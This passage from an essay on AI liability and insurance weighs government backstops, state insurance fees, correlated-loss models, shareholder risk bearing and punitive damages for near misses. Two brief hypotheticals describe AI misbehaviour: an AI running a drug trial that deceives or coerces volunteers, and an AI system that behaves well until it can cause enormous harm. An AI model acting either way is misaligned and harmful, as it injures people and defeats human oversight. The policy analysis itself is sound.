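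Interest, however, greatly reduces the share of risk that a generation should pass on in this model, because the debt grows before it reaches the next generation. At 2% a year with 30 years between generations, each dollar becomes $1.81, and Gordon and Varian's formula implies that a generation should pass on only about 30% of its own risk. At 1%, it should pass on about 55%. Brumm, Feng and colleagues (2021) similarly find that low government borrowing rates support transfers between generations that can go in either direction, depending on events, but not a permanent policy of taking from the young.

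The result also requires that shocks have no permanent effects. If a disaster permanently lowers output, it harms later generations too. Historically, countries have regained roughly half of the consumption they lost in disasters, which suggests that borrowing could help with perhaps half of the loss from a typical disaster.

A loan cannot make next decade's food or electricity available today. After a disaster, a country that wants to consume more than it produces has to run down its capital or borrow from abroad, and a global disaster leaves few foreigners able to lend. If the disaster causes extinction, there is no later generation to repay the debt.

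Later voters might also refuse to pay. In one of Gordon and Varian's political models, the young slightly outnumber the old and repeal the scheme as soon as it requires them to give their parents money. In the other, groups lobby in proportion to what they have at stake, and a scheme like Social Security survives. The second model seems closer to how governments have treated their debts after wars, though those debts were easier to justify to later taxpayers than a bailout of an AI company would be.

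AI could strengthen the case for borrowing. Lucas and Phaup report the argument that technological progress will make later generations richer, so they should carry part of today's liabilities. If AI recovers from the accident and growth speeds up, a dollar will matter much less to those generations.

### Wider taxes and ready money

A government can also tax people who own no shares. This helps little with a small bill, which 10 million people can bear almost as easily as 100 million. But a $1 trillion bill comes to $10,000 each for 100 million people and $100,000 each for 10 million, who could not pay it if they had only $70,000 each. A broad tax therefore helps most when the bill is large compared with shareholders' wealth, and it stops helping when everyone else has lost as much as the shareholders.

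Taxing the people who gained from AI may be worth more. In the earlier example of a boom that enriched AI owners but left the typical household poorer, the owners could bear a liability risk at less than a hundredth of the cost to such households. Under limited liability, a court can take only what those owners have invested in the developer that caused the harm, but a tax can reach the rest of their wealth. The tax fails if the accident has destroyed that wealth, or if the owners can move it abroad or have enough influence to block the tax.

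The fourth advantage is that a government can raise the money after the event by selling bonds. An insurer that promises $100 billion for a single event has to keep about that much available, which at Shavell's rate of 4% costs $4 billion a year on top of any charge for risk. Lucas and Phaup note that lenders trust government debt partly because taxpayers have a firmer duty to repay it, so part of the government's saving is an illusion. The rest is real as long as lenders keep that trust. In the worst disasters they may not, and a government that prints the money instead pays victims in a currency that is losing value.

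### Nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks

The United States has two programmes for disasters that private insurers would not cover alone. One is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to get commercial nuclear power started. The Act makes reactor owners assume all liability for harm to the public and, after a severe radioactive release, give up most of their legal defences. In return, it caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts for large reactors.

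| Layer | Who pays | Most it pays for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The damaged plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares after the accident | $158.0 million per reactor, or about $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Losses above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount or source of money |

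The first layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Like the mutual insurer discussed earlier, the industry pool doesn't require anyone to set money aside. But no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims might wait almost seven years for the full amount.

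No American nuclear accident has yet gone beyond the first layer of insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, and they advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, so compensation for roughly half of the loss would depend on a vote in Congress.

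The terrorism programme began in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made terrorism cover almost impossible to buy. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the programme's terms for 2025. The Treasury Secretary must first certify an attack as terrorism, and insured losses must exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

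Insurers pay nothing in advance for federal terrorism reinsurance. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* explains that under an earlier version of the law, the government had to recover its spending on losses up to a set level by taxing commercial policyholders afterwards, including those without terrorism insurance. For losses up to that level, the programme is closer to an emergency loan than to insurance.

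The federal terrorism insurance backstop has never had to pay, and it depends on Congress renewing it. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Senator Crapo. The current law expires at the end of 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend the programme to 2034, and the Senate passed a different version on 28 September, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. The extension was not yet law in early December, when Newsroom America reported that a House vote was still to come.

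### Backstops for AI

The terrorism programme as it stands would cover few AI disasters, because an accident is not an act of terrorism. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the programme doesn't suit even ordinary cyber losses and proposes a separate federal reinsurance programme for them.

CSIS prefers a scheme modeled on Price-Anderson, because private insurers and the industry would pay before the government. It cites an outline in an industry report with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and the government covering losses above both. It wants Congress to prepare the law now but to collect data on AI incidents first, since nobody can sensibly set the amount each layer covers without it. The law would also have to define which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. As a warning, CSIS cites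 the dispute over whether a war exclusion applied to Merck's losses of roughly $1.4 billion from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. That dispute was not settled until 2024.

Congress has promised only to consider further help for large reactors, so CSIS overstates their guarantee when it says the federal government backs both nuclear layers. An AI pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear one. Five developers would each owe $6 billion to fill a $30 billion pool, probably just as customers were leaving all of them. The pool would cover only 1% of a $3 trillion loss, so the government layer is the important part of the design, but CSIS gives no figure for it.

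Copying the nuclear liability cap could even reduce what victims receive. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, several times the proposed pool. If the law limited its liability to its share of the private layers, taxpayers or victims would bear losses the company could have paid.

CSIS adds that if AI turns out to be insurable, the backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing. This is true only of cash payments, because taxpayers can bear a risk without ever having to pay out. If they carry a 1% annual risk for ten years, for example, they have about a 90% chance of paying nothing.

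Trout proposes a more direct form of state insurance. Developers would have to join if they trained models above a set level of effective compute, which is the amount of calculation multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. They would pay the government a fee for each training run:

1. A government agency estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do.
2. A regular survey asks independent experts, insurers and the developers themselves how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute.
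3. The agency combines the two into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.

The survey would pay people for honest answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. For example, if respondents expect 20% of the group to put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but 35% do, those who gave the high answer get the bonus. Honesty is the best strategy if most others are honest, because people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it expect.

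Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would therefore exclude a company's own answers when calculating its fee, make independent experts the large majority, and punish collusion. The method can reveal what experts believe, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

The agency's fees could discourage even risks of extinction, for which nobody could pay afterwards, because it collects them before any disaster. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a fee of $3.4 billion for American lives alone, and a 1 in 10,000 chance would justify $340 billion. Experts could easily disagree about the risk by that factor of 100, and whether a developer could afford to train the model would depend on whose estimate the agency used. Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research, adding the most public money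 to projects that many developers support.

### Charging for the backstop

A free government guarantee may increase the losses it covers. Douglas Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, testified that the terrorism programme shifts the cost of attacks from property owners to taxpayers without reducing it. Without the programme, he said, owners would do more to protect themselves, so total losses might be lower. Higher premiums could also speed up the development of mutual pools and catastrophe bonds. A free AI backstop would similarly undercut the market for AI catastrophe bonds before it began.

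Even without a formal backstop, a government may end up covering losses. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or leave disaster victims without help. Beider and Torregrosa (2020), in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, note that the terrorism programme would reduce demands for other aid after a large attack. Developers may therefore already have an unwritten guarantee that they pay nothing for.

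Gordon and Varian show when a charge can keep investors from taking too much risk. If investors pass half of their bad luck to the next generation but keep all of the extra return they expect from taking risks, they take too much risk. If the next generation also gets half of the extra return, investors take the right amount. The charge on an AI developer therefore has to include the risk premium and fall when the developer makes its systems safer.

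Suppose a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would remove the 1% risk in the $100 billion guarantee. With a free backstop, the developer saves nothing by adopting it. With a fee equal to the expected loss, the developer saves $1 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it still refuses. It adopts the safeguard only with the $4 billion fee, which reflects a 30% slump. A fee can therefore track a developer's risk exactly and still be too low to make it careful enough.

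The existing programmes fall far short of this. After an accident, Price-Anderson's industry pool charges every reactor the same amount, however safe it is, and Trout points out that the government's indemnity fees depended only on a plant's maximum power. R Street's *CBO confirms private insurers could take on way more terrorism risk* argues that charging terrorism insurers according to risk would lead them to reward customers who protect their buildings.

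Whether a government could set such a fee for AI depends on why private cover is missing. Gordon and Varian observe that a state can prevent only the riskiest customers from buying insurance by making everyone join. If insurers stay away because they can't see how careful a customer is, the state has the same problem unless it can inspect what they can't. Developers would also lobby for a low fee. Lucas and Phaup report that more proposals using the same device followed once people in Washington understood that the energy guarantees appeared free in the budget.

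## What remains of the case for placing losses on developers

Insurers, bond investors and taxpayers can each take on part of a large AI loss, but a court first has to decide whether the developer owes anything. Strict liability would make the developer pay for losses that occur despite reasonable precautions, which victims would bear under a negligence rule.

### One injurer and many victims

In *Correlated Accidents*, Franzoni (2016) works out which rule shares that risk better. In the model, one injurer can harm n people, who all face the same chance of the same loss. The variance of each person's loss is σ², and the average correlation between their losses is ρ. Dislike of risk is measured by absolute risk aversion, a, which is γ divided by wealth.

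1. Under negligence, each victim bears only their own loss. Their risk premiums add up to ½ × a(victims) × nσ². Correlation makes no difference, because nobody bears more than one loss.
2. Under strict liability, the injurer bears all the losses together. As in an insurer's pool, their variance is nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ], so the premium is ½ × a(injurer) × nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].
3. Strict liability therefore shares risk better only if

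a(injurer) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] < a(victims).

If the injurer dislikes risk as much as the victims do, any positive correlation between the victims' losses favours negligence, and any negative correlation favours strict liability. Suppose a bottler knows that exactly one bottle in a batch contains a mouse. Each customer faces a small risk, but a strictly liable bottler is certain to pay for one mouse, so strict liability removes the uncertainty.

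General Motors had the opposite problem with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags. The company acknowledged 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and by the end of 2015 it faced 4,400 claims. American law applies strict liability to manufacturing defects like the mouse, but something close to negligence to design defects like the switch. Franzoni argues that correlation can justify the difference. A flaw in an AI model is much more like the switch, because every copy of the model has the flaw.

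According to Franzoni, the legal scholars Richard Epstein and George Priest made the related argument in the 1980s that correlated claims can make liability insurance prohibitively expensive, so companies should not always have to compensate consumers for defective products. They worried mainly about legal changes that create thousands of similar claims at once. Martin Nell and Andreas Richter later modelled victims whose losses are perfectly correlated, and found that the best level of damages falls towards zero as the number of victims grows without limit. That result does not hold if the injurer can buy insurance, even at a price above the expected loss.

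### From one injurer to millions of shareholders

Franzoni's formula treats the injurer as a single decision-maker with a given dislike of risk. The following extension, which is not in his article, divides the injurer's loss among N equal shareholders who are as averse to risk as the victims. As in the Arrow–Lind theorem, the shareholders' premiums total 1/N of what a single owner would face, so the company's absolute risk aversion is in effect a/N. The cost of risk under strict liability, divided by its cost under negligence, is then

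[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / N.

Suppose a million people each have $100,000 in wealth, γ = 4, and a 1% chance of losing $10,000, with a correlation of 0.01 between their losses. Their risk premiums total $19.8 million. If the company's 100 million shareholders, with the same wealth and γ, bore the losses instead, their premiums would total about $2,000. The total premium is about 10,000 times smaller when the company bears the risk, even though the losses are positively correlated and there are many victims.

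Franzoni also considers accidents that always harm k people out of n. If such accidents are rare, 1 + (n − 1)ρ is almost exactly k. The ratio is then k/N, the number of people hurt in one accident divided by the number of shareholders. The next table assumes 100 million shareholders.

| People at risk | Correlation | People hurt in one accident | Shareholders' risk cost compared with victims' |
|---|---|---|---|
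| 1 million | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 1/100 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1 million | 1/100 |
| 100 million | 1 | 100 million | Equal |
| 300 million | 1 | 300 million | 3 times as high |

Correlation alone is therefore a weak argument against making a widely held company pay. Far more people own a stake in General Motors, directly or through funds, than the roughly 400 killed or injured because of its faulty ignition switch. Those owners could bear the risk better than the victims could, so risk sharing can't explain why the law is more lenient about a large carmaker's designs. Shareholders lose this advantage only when an accident hurts about as many people as there are shareholders, and such a loss would usually be economy-wide.

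Unequal stakes reduce the advantage, but not by much. In the earlier example of a founder worth $50 billion who owns a fifth of the company, the founder and 10 million small investors bear risk about as well as 7 million equal shareholders would. Companies may also act more cautiously than this formula implies. Franzoni lists several reasons, including bankruptcy costs, the difficulty of raising money after a loss, and managers whose pay depends on profits. Some of these are real costs to society. But the company would lose the comparison in the table's first row only if it were as averse to risk as one with about 10,000 owners.

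The ratio leaves out the charge for losses that occur when everyone is poorer. If the slump hurts victims and shareholders equally, that charge is the same whichever group bears the loss. In the earlier slump example, spreading the $10 billion loss across 100 million people instead of a million would save $143 million, but the remaining cost would still be four times the expected loss.

### When shareholders are also victims

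In an economy-wide loss, many of the people who own the developer will also have claims against it. *Intraportfolio Litigation* (Rose and Squire, 2011) examines a similar problem in lawsuits between public companies. An investor who owns the same fraction of both companies pays the damages through one holding and receives them through the other, less the lawyers' fees. Critics had already made this point about class actions in which shareholders sue their own company for fraud, and Rose and Squire extend it to lawsuits between companies generally.

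Damages still help victims who own no shares. Suppose an AI failure costs 100 million people $10,000 each, or $1 trillion in total. Half of them have $200,000 each and own the developer in equal parts. The other half have $50,000 each and own no shares. If the developer compensates everyone in full, each shareholder pays $20,000 and gets $10,000 back, so $500 billion returns to the shareholders and $500 billion goes to the people without shares. If legal costs are 10% of the award, it costs $100 billion to transfer that $500 billion to the people without shares.

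Moving some money from shareholders to people without shares is worthwhile because the accident takes 20% of the wealth of people without shares but only 5% of shareholders' wealth. With γ = 4, an extra dollar becomes worth about 2.4 times as much as before to people without shares and 1.2 times as much to shareholders. Full compensation goes too far, however, because under Borch's rule for efficient sharing, ignoring legal costs, everyone should lose the same 8% of their wealth. People without shares should get back $6,000 of the $10,000 they each lost, and shareholders should get nothing. That would cost $300 billion instead of $1 trillion, although courts have no practical way to pay only the victims who own no shares.

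Common ownership also affects how much investors want a developer to spend on prevention. Suppose a safeguard would prevent an average of $1 million of harm to other companies. By Rose and Squire's reasoning, index investors who own 20% of the developer and 50% of those companies should want the developer to buy it at any price up to $2.5 million, because they pay a fifth of the cost and get half of the benefit. A founder who owns 20% of the developer and nothing else gains nothing from the safeguard unless the developer would be liable for the harm.

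Even investors who want more safety may be unable to get it, because they can't follow every decision at every company they own. Instead, they pay managers according to their own company's profits, so a manager gains by pushing costs onto other companies in the same portfolio. Rose and Squire argue that lawsuits correct this by charging the harm to the company whose managers caused it. The damages may only move money between an investor's own holdings, but they change what the managers earn. This reason for liability gets stronger as investors diversify, but it holds only if lawsuits influence managers enough to justify the legal costs.

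### How damages fall short of the social cost

Liability can deter a developer that is a poor risk bearer, as long as the developer expects to pay for the harm and can do something to prevent it. But ordinary damages give developers too little reason to prevent very large disasters.

Suppose an AI failure has a 1% chance of costing the United States 30% of a year's output, or $9 trillion. The expected harm is $90 billion. With γ = 4, people would give up 0.63% of their consumption to avoid the risk, which is worth about $189 billion if consumption equals output. If developers paid damages equal to the harm, they would pay on average less than half of the social cost, because such damages don't reflect that losing a dollar hurts people more in a disaster than in a normal year.

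Share prices could correct this when the developer can pay the damages, because investors already mark shares down more for liabilities that fall due in a slump. Managers who follow the share price would then take suitable care, and a court that also multiplied the damages by the marginal-utility weight would count the effect of the slump twice. But managers who look only at expected losses, as in the earlier safeguard example, would still take too little care.

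Bankruptcy weakens deterrence much more than the missing weight does. The next table compares the social cost of the $9 trillion risk with what a developer might lose. Like Anthropic, the developer has about $131 billion on hand, and it is worth $800 billion in total.

| 1% chance of a $9 trillion loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Social cost | $189 billion |
| Expected damages if the developer could pay in full | $90 billion |
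| Expected loss to shareholders if the company becomes worthless | $8 billion |
| Expected payment from the money on hand | $1.3 billion |

A safeguard that removed this risk for $20 billion would be well worth the cost to society, but shareholders who counted only their expected loss would reject it. Even if they applied the disaster weight to that loss, the company's collapse would count for about $32 billion, a sixth of the social cost. If the accident would drive away the company's customers and make it worthless anyway, a damages award adds nothing to what shareholders stand to lose.

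Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. But five very rich developers might hold roughly $650 billion between them, about 4% of the $16 trillion that the post cites as the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

Negligence can also account for the marginal-utility weight. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, shows that when victims have no insurance, the legal standard of care should value each dollar of harm avoided at what a dollar is worth to the victim after the accident. In one example, someone with an income of $70,000 faces a 1% risk of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $500. With γ = 0.3, preventing that risk is worth up to $583. With γ = 4, the same calculation gives about $7,700. A developer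 could therefore fall below the standard by rejecting a safeguard that costs several times the expected harm.

This works only if courts know what reasonable care is. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence would require only well-established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Courts in negligence cases also rarely consider whether a company should have built the product at all. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to invent a new safeguard or delay a release, even if no court would have thought to require it. This is probably the best remaining argument for strict liability over negligence for large AI harms, and it doesn't depend on shareholders being good at bearing losses.

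Deterrence still doesn't justify full compensation in every case. Like Shavell, Franzoni finds that the best level of damages under strict liability is somewhat less than the harm. When one product can harm many people at once, correlation between their losses has an ambiguous effect. It strengthens the case for leaving some risk with the victims, but it also makes the injurer more careful.

### Charging for near misses

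If a developer wouldn't be able to pay for a catastrophe, the law could make it pay beforehand. Weil would do this through punitive damages, which the developer would owe on top of compensation after a small accident that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The failure was survivable, but the developer could not have been sure of that when it released the system. If the court finds that the release carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 people harmed, that is $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 in compensation.

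Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total harm the developer could expect to pay for in ordinary lawsuits. EP measures how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if the developer took steps to prevent this plaintiff's kind of injury, and EA is the average of EP over all the injuries.

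Suppose the same system also makes billing errors that cost another 100 people $100,000 each. Preventing the deception would reduce the risk of catastrophe ten times as much as preventing the billing errors. With N still at $2 billion, each trial participant gets about $18.2 million and each billing victim about $1.8 million. The developer therefore has a much stronger reason to fix the deception. Unless the developer eliminates near misses altogether, making them rarer without reducing the risk of catastrophe doesn't help it, because CT falls and each award rises.

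In the clinical-trial example, the developer pays enough only if a near miss was certain. If the chance was only 10%, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected catastrophic harm. The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm expected before release. CT is then $1 million instead of $10 million, and each participant gets $200 million. But Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which brings the award back to $20 million each.

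The correct award could also bankrupt the developer. Punitive damages would have to total $20 billion if the chance of a near miss were 10%, and $200 billion if it were 1%, which is more than even Anthropic has on hand. A developer with $131 billion available can be charged in full for this $2 billion risk only if the chance of a near miss is at least about 1.5%. For the $9 trillion risk, whose social cost is $189 billion, it could not pay enough even if a near miss were certain.

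For smaller risks, the timing suits shareholders. A $2 billion award for a failed clinical trial would probably come in an ordinary year, so millions of shareholders could bear it for little more than its expected cost. Because investors would therefore not add the marginal-utility weight themselves, the court would have to include it in N. A 0.2% chance of losing 30% of output has an expected cost of $18 billion, but people would pay about $38 billion to avoid it.

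If the aim were compensation, the punitive damages would go to the wrong people. Each trial participant would receive 200 times their loss, while the victims of a later catastrophe might get nothing. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that legislation could divert part of the damages into an AI safety fund. That would reduce the windfall without weakening deterrence.

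### Trout's objections

Trout prefers fees that a government insurer would collect before each training run and raises four objections to Weil's proposal. Weil addresses each objection in his article or in an interview, although he was not replying to Trout directly.

Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It would also change a doctrine that applies to all of tort law. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the actual harm. Weil agrees that courts are unlikely to make the change themselves. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he argues that a statute could remove the malice requirement and give developers fair notice, which might also satisfy the Supreme Court. This seems a good answer in principle,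 but it means the proposal depends on legislators.

Trout also doubts that courts will find enough small harms that are reliably linked to catastrophic risks. Weil replies that no near miss has to occur, as long as developers expect that one is likely enough to be worth preventing. He admits that the scheme fails if developers can be confident a catastrophe would come without warning, or if they can prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula's ratio of EP to EA addresses the second problem only if a near miss still occurs and can be brought to court.

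Even with a clear near miss, Trout expects courts' estimates of the catastrophic risk to be ad hoc and to vary widely. Weil told Filan that jurors don't need to be accurate, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. He also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and before they have seen how a system fails. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, with damages rising for each item that applies on a checklist of dangerous features. Weil thinks the checklist would be arbitrary and would still require judgment.

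Weil's reply about random errors works only for awards that the developer can pay in full. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, and a jury is equally likely to choose $20 billion or $180 billion. The jury is right on average, but a developer with $131 billion would go bankrupt under the larger award and pay only $131 billion. Its average payment would be $75.5 billion, about a quarter less than the correct award.

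Trout still objects that such damages send developers a weak and noisy signal, so hiring better lawyers may look like a less risky investment than improving safety. Weil's best answer is to require developers to buy more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that underestimated the risk would then have to convince a more cautious insurer before it could release a system. Weil told Filan that current policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. He would start with a low limit on what counts as insurable and raise it for a developer that could show it had bought more cover. The proposal would therefore depend heavily on how well insurers can judge a developer's safety.

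### Would insurance make developers more careful?

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines when that happens. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

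The usual case for compulsory insurance is that a company without enough money to pay for its accidents has too little reason to prevent them. Trout cites research on environmental damage that supports this, and a study finding that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But he concludes that a shortage of money is not the main problem for leading AI developers. He considers whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that. Several startups probably could not, based on their finances in mid-2025, although Anthropic has since become much richer.

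Trout thinks neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, ready for accidents. That seems plausible for losses of that size, but we can infer little from it about a $9 trillion loss, which no developer could pay.

The paper finds stronger reasons for developers to neglect catastrophic risks:

- Developers are racing for market share. Customers reward a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes, but they can't easily see whether it is less likely to cause a rare disaster.
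- Rivals can copy much of what safety research discovers, so each developer has an incentive to let others pay for it.
- A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power.
- Developers may expect the government to rescue an industry that matters for national security.
- Founders of young companies tend to be optimistic, and the most optimistic may take the greatest risks.

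Liability can make some of these problems more expensive for a developer, but it can't remove them all. For example, a developer that releases a powerful model may push its rivals to move faster and take less care. Weil wrote for the Institute for Law & AI that holding the first developer liable for harm a rival later causes because of this race would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

Trout prefers a law that would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic harm, ideally through one mutual that they own together. The law would bar each developer from setting up its own insurer. The mutual could pay for safety research that benefits all its members and require them all to take the same precautions. He would leave everyday harms out of the requirement, because existing policies probably cover most of them and customers already punish unreliable products. Today's policies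 almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which include some of the most likely causes of an economy-wide loss.

Nuclear power offers some support for a mutual. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners created an organisation to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Their mutual insurer requires membership and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. But the plants already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before the accident, and federal regulators can also revoke a careless operator's licence. The industry's improved safety is therefore weak evidence that insurance alone would make AI developers careful.

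Congress created the nuclear industry pool, which collects money only after an accident, in 1975. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that the plant owners did not build an effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers might similarly ignore joint liability until they had to pay for an accident.

Even a good insurer would have limited reason to worry about the largest losses. If it covers at most $20 billion, a 1% chance of a $9 trillion disaster costs it $200 million in expectation, about 0.2% of the expected cost to society. It would still require safeguards against a catastrophe if the same safeguards prevented smaller claims. Weil's proposal for punitive damages also depends on a link between small accidents and large ones. Neither approach would do much about an AI system that behaved well until it could cause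 enormous harm, because insurers would have no earlier claims to learn from and courts would have no near misses to punish.
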